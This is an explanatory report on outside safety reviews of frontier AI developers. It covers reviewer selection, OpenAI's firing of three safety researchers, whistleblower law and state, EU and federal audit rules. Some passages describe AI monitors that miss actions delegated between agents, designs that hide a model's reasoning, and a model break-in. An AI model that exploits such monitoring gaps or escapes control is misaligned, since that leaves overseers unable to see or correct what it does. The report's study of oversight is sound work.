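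Random assignment would do the most to stop developers from seeking out friendly reviewers, but it needs a larger pool of firms. With three qualified firms, a random draw would return last year's evaluator a third of the time, and a developer could keep on good terms with all three. SecureBio also specialises in biological risks and METR in loss of control, so choosing between them at random would make no sense. For now it would be more practical to let each developer's directors choose the main evaluator, and have an outside body choose at random which tests a second team repeats. This would need fewer people and would keep the repeat testing that may have been the most effective part of the Gujarat reform.

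A government can fund reviews without having a commercial interest in the result. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests models and is among METR's funders. But a government that wants its country's AI companies to lead the world may not welcome a severe report on one of them, and a minister can cut the reviewer's budget. A public reviewer would also have to pay enough to attract people whom developers are trying to hire.

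More money will not quickly solve the shortage of people. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers despite its funds. In his interview with Kahn, Brundage proposes combining people from audit firms, security testers, safety non-profits and universities, so that nobody needs every skill. Mixed teams would also make it easier to find reviewers without ties to a developer, since a financial auditor or hospital safety inspector is much less likely than an AI specialist to have worked at one. These reviewers could examine records and decision procedures while a smaller number of AI specialists concentrate on the models.

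## When managers and reviewers disagree

A reviewer with no ties to a developer will still disagree with its managers, probably more often than a friendlier one would. More testing will settle some of these disagreements, but someone with authority over both sides has to decide those that testing can't settle.

### Facts, risk, scope and secrets

Disagreements about facts are the easiest to settle. If a reviewer thinks a monitor misses some of a model's actions and the engineers think it catches them all, they can plant some forbidden actions and count how many the monitor reports. They should agree beforehand on what result would settle the disagreement, because otherwise either side could explain away a result it dislikes. If the test can't finish before the launch date, someone still has to decide what to do in the meantime.

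People who agree on the facts can still disagree about how much risk to accept. Christopher Scolese and Bryan O'Connor, the NASA officials who advised against launching Discovery in 2006, said publicly that they did not think falling foam threatened the crew's safe return. Michael Griffin, who overruled them, accepted that foam might damage the shuttle. They disagreed about whether keeping the space station's construction on schedule was worth risking a shuttle, a question no experiment could have answered.

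A disagreement about facts can also turn, without anyone saying so, into one about how much risk to accept. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives about an earlier warning. According to the letter, two employees told OpenAI executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the planned release dates. The lawmakers relied on The New York Times, so this is a third-hand account. If it is accurate, the executives did not deny the problem, and a better test of the monitors would not have changed their answer.

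Testing can't settle arguments over scope either, because reviewers often can't show that a record matters until they have read it. METR's investigation of the break-in caused such an argument inside OpenAI. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, while Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, worried that METR would get too little access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry.

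Politicians then took up the same complaint. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) said on 2 September that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of the investigation and that OpenAI had failed to release the logs he had asked for. A week later, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited reports in a letter that OpenAI might have limited the audit. When reviewers ask for managers' records, a board committee would be a better judge of the request than the managers themselves. If the committee refuses, the reviewers can at least say publicly which records they were denied.

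Arguments about confidentiality are partly factual, since an expert can check whether rivals already know a supposed secret. But someone must also decide how much commercial harm is acceptable to inform the public, and at present the company that would be harmed usually decides. A person both sides trust could read the disputed passages and rule on them within a few days.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

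In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after an investigation into leaked secrets. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper on the value of reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Wang was one of the paper's co-authors. By the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning.

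Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal asking companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel that included Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

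Meanwhile, Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation by METR and Redwood. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the logs, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the three had set their messages to disappear.

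About a week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

Korbak, Balesni and Wang each say OpenAI gave them a different reason for firing them. In posts quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang said OpenAI told her it was because she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had once given her that access for her work and didn't remove it when she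 asked. She said that in September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told The Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes Wang's case harder to understand.

On 8 October the three dismissed researchers published a four-page letter. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they addressed it to board members, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to support open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or restrict METR's work. According to the newsletter thezvi, they also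 asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly the next day. They said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and committed a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and in an internal memo the company said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. OpenAI told NPR, whose report KJZZ republished, that the three had broken its policies more than once and had mishandled information outside their work with the evaluators. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI also said that it had found a pattern of misconduct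 and had not approved the use of Signal for this work, but that Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals.

OpenAI has not publicly identified the information, the people who received it or the rules that the three broke. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. Disappearing messages would hide a leak, but Korbak says that people throughout Silicon Valley use them as a basic security precaution. Once the messages are gone, nobody can use them to show that there was no leak.

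The researchers haven't proved their explanation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports Korbak's belief that OpenAI fired him for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. But he had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad the company let him say so. Balesni has allowed for a less sinister explanation, and The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as partly wishing it were "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". To test these explanations, an outsider would need to see the policies in force in September, the permission Balesni says he had, and how OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal for work.

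In their letter of 29 October, the House Democrats asked for some of this. They wanted to know by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. On 16 November OpenAI named METR among its embedded assessors, so it did not end the relationship, as the three had feared it would. But it granted narrower access than Altman had pledged. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Balesni as saying that in his last week he saw auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment.

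### Witnesses whom managers can dismiss

Outside reviewers rely on employees to tell them where to look. Sydney Von Arx, whose criticism of OpenAI's programme appeared earlier, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". Even an evaluator with a secure income and a contract that protects its right to publish may learn little if the people who know about a problem are afraid to mention it.

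Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable whatever OpenAI's motive was, because employees who don't know which rule the three broke can't be sure of obeying it. If an engineer would lose $2 million in pay and shares by being fired, and she thinks a frank talk with an evaluator carries a 5 per cent chance of dismissal, her expected loss from the talk is $100,000. Clear rules that cut the chance to one in 1,000 would reduce that to $2,000, though she would still gain nothing personally from talking.

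The employees assigned to help a reviewer are the most exposed to retaliation. They handle sensitive material every day and have to judge what the reviewer may see, so a manager who wants to fire one can probably find a rule they broke. But a real leaker might also take such a post. OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

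A developer could reassure its staff by requiring a board committee to read the evidence before managers dismiss anyone who has recently worked with an outside reviewer. The committee would keep personal details private but could tell the reviewer whether it agreed with the decision. Reviewers can also routinely interview many employees, so that meeting with a reviewer does not mark someone as an informant.

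### Dissent at the nuclear regulator and at NASA

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a formal procedure for its own staff to challenge its decisions. An engineer who disagrees with a technical judgement can take these steps:

1. She raises the matter informally with her supervisor.
2. If the decision is still in draft and she is involved in it, she can file a *non-concurrence*. Managers must answer her written reasons before they sign the document.
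3. Once the NRC has adopted a position, she can file a *differing professional opinion*. She describes the official view, her own view, and what could happen if the agency does not change course.
4. A senior manager appoints a panel of people who did not take part in the original decision. She can suggest names for one of the seats.
5. The panel studies the issue and reports to the senior manager, who decides.
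6. She can appeal, usually to the agency's executive director for operations. If she agrees, the NRC can publish the file when the case closes.

Michael Peck, a former senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the procedure in July 2013. He argued that the owner had not shown that important equipment met the terms of the plant's licence, given new findings about nearby earthquake faults. The panel disagreed with him, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014, but outsiders could read his argument and the agency's answer. The process took about 14 months, and the plant kept running throughout. An AI developer that released a major model every 110 days would release almost four in that time.

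One case cannot show how often the NRC's dissenters are right or how often they win. The agency has also worried about reprisal against employees who raise concerns. In a study of the problem that its staff completed in 2018, some employees who had used the formal routes said their careers had suffered. Even a fair review of an engineer's argument by an NRC panel may not stop her supervisor from giving her duller work the following year.

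NASA's route for formal dissent is better suited to a launch. Someone who loses an argument can accept the decision, disagree but support it, or dissent formally. In a formal dissent, the two sides jointly write up the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendation. They take this up the two chains of command described earlier. In an urgent case they can present it orally, provided everyone affected has notice, and write it up afterwards.

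The joint account is the part of NASA's process most worth copying. When a manager and a reviewer must list the facts they agree on, they quickly find out whether they disagree about a measurement or about how much danger to accept. The joint account also prevents the manager from presenting a weak version of the reviewer's case to the chief executive. But there is little public evidence on how often NASA's staff formally dissent or how often their dissent changes a decision.

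Both agencies also employ civil servants, who have traditionally been hard to fire. Most American companies can fire an employee without giving a reason, so a developer that copied these procedures without adding job protection would ask its staff to take a larger risk.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Employees often discover what auditors and regulators miss. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, auditors 10 per cent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 per cent. Journalists and industry-specific regulators each exposed 13 per cent.

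In 82 per cent of the cases where the employee who exposed the fraud was named, that employee alleged that the company had responded by firing them, pressuring them into leaving or significantly changing their duties. Employees who remained anonymous may have fared better. The study also covers only frauds that somebody exposed, so it doesn't show how many employees knew of a fraud and kept quiet.

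Financial rewards seem to have made employees more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes a fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money it recovers. This reward matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 per cent in industries where the reward was not available. Health care differs from those industries in other ways, but the gap is large.

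AI safety has no close equivalent to this reward. A flaw in a model's safeguards isn't usually fraud, and if an employee's warning prevents an accident, the government recovers no money to share. An employee who reports one has to rely on protection from punishment.

### Protection for staff at AI developers

The main American law written for these employees is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing a covered employee for a protected report or using a contract to prevent one. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a *catastrophic risk*. The Act limits this term to incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than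 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and that arise in certain ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally, update the employee monthly on the response, and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. In court, an employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the report. If a case like that of the three OpenAI researchers reached this stage, the company could no longer rely on a general reference to trust.

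The Act has three large gaps:

- It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who stumbles on the same danger may fall outside it, as do contractors and embedded evaluators.
- Many serious faults are neither catastrophic nor a breach of the Act. A reviewer has a firmer case if the fault breaks the developer's published safety framework, because the Act requires large developers to comply with theirs.
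- It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and colleagues with power to investigate. Outside evaluators and journalists are not on the list.

Under these terms, the Act might recognise the channels Balesni used when he spoke to an executive and a board member, though he would have trouble fitting a warning about future model designs into its definition of danger. Korbak's conversations with METR would not be protected merely because METR was investigating safety. California's general whistleblower law fills part of the gap for other employees by protecting anyone who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or a superior. Since August 2026, European rules on reporting breaches of the AI Act have protected contractors as well as employees.

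Some companies also promise to protect people who raise concerns. OpenAI prohibits retaliation against them and recognises their right to make legally protected disclosures. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* defines misconduct to include breaches of AI safety law and "intentional violations" of the company's own safety policies. Accidentally leaving a model unmonitored might not count, although OpenAI invites employees to report problems that the policy doesn't list. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) called the policy the most comprehensive public commitment from a leading AI company, at a time when xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published none. AIWI disclosed that it had discussed the policy with OpenAI.

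VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprints "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a June 2024 open letter from current and former employees of AI companies. The employees asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They also asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risk. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that one departing researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave up his equity so that he could criticise OpenAI. SB 53 now provides much of what the employees wanted for reporting to boards and public authorities, but no protected route to an independent expert body.

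### A hole in monitoring a week before release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model next Monday. This Monday, a reviewer on its safety team finds that when one AI agent hands work to another, the monitor does not cover what the second agent does. Engineers need two weeks to fix this gap. Monitoring failures can matter a great deal. According to Constantin, OpenAI said in October that when it replayed the Hugging Face incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. Detecting a known incident is easier than catching a new one, but 30 hours would be ample time to stop an attack.

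The reviewer first goes to the engineer who runs the monitor. He doubts that the hole is real, so they plant 200 forbidden actions in delegated work. The monitor reports none of them, which settles the question by Tuesday. The matter could stall at this stage if he says he is too busy or keeps asking for more examples without saying how many would convince him.

She then goes to the product head, who accepts the result but wants to launch anyway. A two-week delay would cost $3 million. Both put the chance of a serious incident before the fix at 1 per cent. An incident would cause $500 million of harm, of which the company would pay $100 million. The product head prefers to launch because the company's expected loss is only $1 million, less than the cost of the delay. The reviewer counts all of the harm, an expected $5 million, and prefers to wait. More testing will not settle the disagreement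 while they agree on the 1 per cent. They might launch on time with delegation between agents switched off, if customers can do without it for two weeks. Otherwise, the most likely way for the fix to stall is a promise to make it soon after launch, with no date and nobody responsible.

On Wednesday she takes the disagreement to the company's safety advisory group, which may not be due to meet until the following week. Its staff may also shorten her finding to "minor monitoring issue, fix under way", and the members will then see nothing to discuss. A joint account like NASA's, with the test result and both estimates of the loss, would be harder to shorten in this way.

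If the group recommends waiting, the chief executive can still refuse. He might decide on Friday after a phone call with the product head and leave no record of whether he knew about the 200 missed actions. He should have to read the joint account and sign a written statement of his reasons, even if he overrules her.

The reviewer's last internal appeal is to the board's safety committee, whose part-time members may not learn of the problem until they read about the launch. She also needs a way to reach them without the chief executive's permission. OpenAI's employees reportedly lacked a similar channel in early 2024. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that they could not confidentially share information with the investigators the board had commissioned to review Altman's conduct.

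Outside the company, she could write to California's attorney general. SB 53 would protect her if she reasonably believed that the hole created a catastrophic danger or broke a monitoring promise in the company's safety framework. But the attorney general is unlikely to act before Monday. An embedded evaluator could look into it sooner. However, SB 53 would not protect her for telling the evaluator, and the company might dispute what the evaluator could publish.

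Time is the main obstacle. If each of the five levels inside the company takes two days, she gets the board's answer three days after the launch. A developer could prevent this by letting a reviewer with a reproduced test result hold a launch for three days, unless a named executive signs an order to continue and informs the board at once. At the same daily rate, a three-day hold costs about $640,000. Waiting for the fix in this example costs $3 million and avoids $5 million of expected harm, a net gain of $2 million. Such holds would therefore be worthwhile if about one in four led to a delay this useful.

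## How laws and public agreements assign the roles

A company that lets its reviewers delay a launch for three days can later take that power away, but a legislature can make this harder. In mid-2026 Illinois became the first American state to require the largest AI developers to hire outside auditors. California, the European Union, the White House and members of Congress have tried other ways of assigning the same roles, most of which leave more decisions to the companies.

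### Which companies need an outside review

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) covers developers of the most advanced models. Those that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year must hire an independent third party to audit them annually, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, notes that the duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies.

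Early drafts of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also required a yearly independent audit, but the enacted law does not. According to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, neither New York's law nor California's SB 53 requires recurring outside review. Both laws rely mainly on developers to assess and disclose their own risks.

In September 2026 California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors, neither of which requires developers to hire one. Under SB 813, the Government Operations Agency will designate auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks as *independent verification organisations* (IVOs). Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers do not have to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to operate in California. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency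 and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

Illinois will require developers to hire auditors from 1 January 2028, but it will not license those auditors first. California will vet auditors without requiring developers to hire them, and a developer could choose a California-designated auditor for its Illinois audit. But the California agency has until the same date to write its criteria, so firms that no state has approved may carry out the first compulsory audits.

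The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The safety chapter applies to models that pose a *systemic risk*, meaning they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Signatories agree to have these models tested by qualified, independent outside evaluators as well as by their own staff.

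The Code allows two exceptions. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that already meets the Code's conditions for comparison. It can also skip the evaluation if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint one. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The first exception is sensible for minor updates, but the company makes the comparison itself, so its managers initially decide whether they need an outside evaluator.

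The White House Accord on Super Intelligence creates no enforceable duties, so it has no exceptions. President Trump signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

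The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would create two levels of compulsory review. *Large* developers, defined as those that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months, would need a yearly audit. *Very large* developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to retain a federally licensed IVO.

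### Roles inside the company

The European code has the most detailed rules on who does what inside a developer. It requires signatories to assign four responsibilities:

- *Oversight*, which can go to a committee of the board.
- *Ownership* of the risks, which can go to the heads of research or product.
- *Support and monitoring*, which can go to a chief risk officer.
- *Assurance*, which can go to a head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate.

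This is close to the internal auditors' three lines, with the board above them. The Code also says that the executive in charge of support and monitoring must not be responsible for core business that may create the risk, such as research or product development. In 2024, Anthropic chose its chief science officer as Responsible Scaling Officer, which would fit this rule only if the officer counted as an owner of the risk and somebody else did the monitoring.

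The Accord has four "layers of controls and audits" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). First, companies agree to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to ensure that the models do not hack other systems. Second, they "empower an internal team" to ensure that these controls work and that any problems are fixed. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are operating as intended. Fourth, an independent board committee oversees this work, receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor or evaluator, and ensures that the company addresses their findings.

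The description of the second layer could fit either a safety team or an internal audit department. A team that must make sure problems are fixed may end up managing the fixes, but internal auditors are supposed to stay out of management decisions. A developer could satisfy the wording with one department that designs the fixes and then reports that they work.

The Accord also does not define what makes a board committee independent. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so even directors with no other tie to the company depend on him for their seats. The Accord does at least give outside reviewers a route to the board, which they would not have if they reported only to the research lead.

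### Following the rules or keeping the risk low

An auditor can check whether a developer kept its promises or whether those promises were good enough. Illinois requires the first kind of audit. According to MS Law Group, auditors must check whether the developer complies with its own published safety framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to test a model's hacking ability for two weeks. The auditor confirms that the tests lasted two weeks and that the people who approved the release received the results. The company has kept this promise, even if two weeks was far too short or the testers did not know how to get the best performance from the model. It could make next year's audit easier to pass by promising only one week. Publishing the framework discourages this somewhat, because customers and journalists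 can compare versions.

The Accord has a similar weakness. Its outside auditor assesses whether controls operate "as intended", but the company decides what the controls are meant to do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a testing method. The companies instead agree to meet regularly to establish standards, so for now they will set most of the standards used to review them.

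The FRONTIER Act would use both kinds of review. A yearly audit would check whether a large developer complies with its own framework, as in Illinois. For very large developers, the licensed IVO would also judge whether the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely resembles SB 53's.

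Under this standard, the IVO must weigh a model's benefits, which is an odd job for an auditor. Two honest assessors could agree that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a disaster and still disagree about the value of faster medical research. The definition also allows a very useful model to carry more risk than a less useful one. Managers will usually know more than the assessor about what the model can do for customers. A fixed risk limit would be easier to audit, though legislators would have to choose and defend the number.

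### Who picks the reviewer, and who counts as independent

The company picks its own reviewer under all of these schemes, although the FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to choose from a federal list. The definitions of independence therefore matter a great deal.

Illinois bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft. Under California's SB 813, the agency must consider whether an IVO operates and is managed independently of the company it assesses, and whether it manages its conflicts of interest. The company may pay the IVO at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO that has serious conflicts, misleads the agency, keeps poor records or has weak security.

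Accenture evaluates Anthropic's models for a fee and also sells products jointly with Anthropic, so whether it could serve as a reviewer would depend on which definition applied. The Accord would not rule it out. In Illinois, its eligibility would depend on whether "financial interest" includes a joint product or only things like shares. California's agency would have to consider whether the sales partnership affects Accenture's judgement, so it could turn Accenture down. The FRONTIER Act would be the strictest, because an IVO must demonstrate its independence from the AI industry as a whole, and Accenture has partnerships with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

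A strict reading of that last rule could also exclude evaluators with fewer conflicts, such as METR, which takes no money from AI companies but has other ties to them. The bill leaves details to regulations, including what IVOs must report about their funding and how they must check their own personnel. Regulators would have to limit licensed assessors' ties to AI companies without excluding too many skilled people.

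California's registry law may also limit the movement of staff between auditors and the companies they audit. *AB 1405*, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of an early draft, describes amendments to that effect. The draft applied to audits required by state law. If the enacted version kept that definition, it would have little effect on frontier developers until California passed its own law requiring them to be audited.

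### Access, reports and consequences

Illinois gives auditors access to all necessary materials, but they must follow the developer's security protocols and confidentiality requirements, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). An auditor with a legal right to records is in a better position than METR was during its investigation at OpenAI, where METR had to notice what was missing and ask for it. But developers and auditors can still disagree about which materials are "necessary," and a developer may use its security rules to slow an inquiry. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed assessors would get unredacted material, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

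The Illinois auditor's findings go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Accounts of the law differ on what the public sees. Carahsoft says the developer publishes both a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, while MS Law Group says the public gets the summary and regulators get a redacted version. If MS Law Group is correct, the attorney general may have to judge a company's compliance from a report with some of the evidence removed.

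The developer must also keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). This may be one of the law's more useful rules, because investigators can compare what the auditor saw with what went wrong after a serious incident, so an auditor who ignores a clear warning risks being found out.

SB 813 requires IVOs to report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and any funding changes that bear on their independence. They don't have to send the state their findings about any particular developer, so an IVO could discover a serious fault, tell only the client and still meet its reporting duty.

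Under the European code, companies send full reports on their models to the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They publish summaries when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. After release, they give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions for further testing, unless the exception for similarly safe models applies.

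| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | EU Code | White House Accord | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, audits from 2028 | Law, criteria due by 2028 | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Voluntary pledge | Bill |
| Who needs a review | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Nobody | Signatories with systemic-risk models, with exceptions | The six signatories | Large and very large developers |
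| Who picks the reviewer | Company | Company, if it wants one | Company | Company | Company, from a licensed list if very large |
| Independence | No financial interest in the developer | No dependence on the client, and no pay tied to results | External and qualified | Not defined | No financial interest either way, and licensed IVOs independent of the industry |
| Access | All necessary materials | Left to the contract | Adequate for the evaluation | Not stated | Unredacted for licensed IVOs |
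| Who gets the report | Emergency agency and attorney general | State gets methods, not findings | AI Office | Board committee | Commerce Department for IVO reports |
| What the public sees | At least a summary | Criteria for IVOs | Summaries where necessary | Not stated | The developer's framework |
| What can follow | Fines for violations | IVO can lose its designation | AI Office can require changes | Board committee sees to repairs | Corrective action or fines |

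New York's law is not in the table because it requires no outside review. Illinois auditors have no veto, so a developer that gets a bad report can keep selling the model unless someone with the power to stop it intervenes.

Illinois' attorney general can fine a developer for failing to obtain an audit or for making false statements about catastrophic risks, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The fine can be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company that must have an audit, with revenue of $500 million, the first fine would be at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, so a developer might reasonably fear the publicity more than the fine.

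The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaches of its transparency and reporting rules, including the yearly audit requirement. A company that went without an auditor for a year could owe up to $365 million. The EU has stronger powers under its AI Act. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself, ask for further safeguards, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. The Commission can also fine the model's provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

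Reviewers could also face consequences under the FRONTIER Act. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, unless it showed that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer's failure to act was to blame. The rule discourages IVOs from doing favours for clients, because a single failure could put them out of business. It could also encourage them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable fault, and developers may then miss the important ones. Regulators could reduce this temptation by requiring IVOs to rank their findings.

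### The FRONTIER Act's progress

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June 2026 discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Under that draft, licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) would have audited every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the narrower bill on 23 July with four colleagues, and the House referred it to two committees.

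After the Hugging Face break-in, Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted the bill to include rules on containing models. He also sought a committee session in September to amend it, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. That month, OpenAI backed mandatory third-party audits at the federal level for the first time, but it did not endorse the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

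The main political dispute is over *preemption*, the power of a federal law to displace state laws. Developers prefer one set of rules, while many legislators don't want to give up the laws their states have already passed. Illinois has prepared for a federal law. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the state's emergency agency must identify federal rules that are at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's own, including on audits, and developers can satisfy the state's requirements by complying with those rules.

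The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that, by 1 December, Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict. It would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

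The original bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it. If Congress passed it unchanged in mid-2027, developers already above the threshold would have until mid-2028 to hire their first compliance auditors. That deadline would fall several months after the Illinois duty starts.

### The case for auditors whom companies choose

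The simplest arrangement is to require an audit and let each company find its own auditor, as Illinois does. The state doesn't need to set up an inspectorate or a licensing office first. A developer can also look for an auditor who understands its systems, and may speak more freely to a firm it trusts with its secrets.

Supporters of the Accord think companies can achieve much of this without a law. Zuckerberg wrote that the Accord's internal controls and layers of audits should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended. A pledge also takes effect sooner than a law that must pass Congress and then wait for regulations. OpenAI cited the Accord when it announced its embedded assessors, less than two months after signing.

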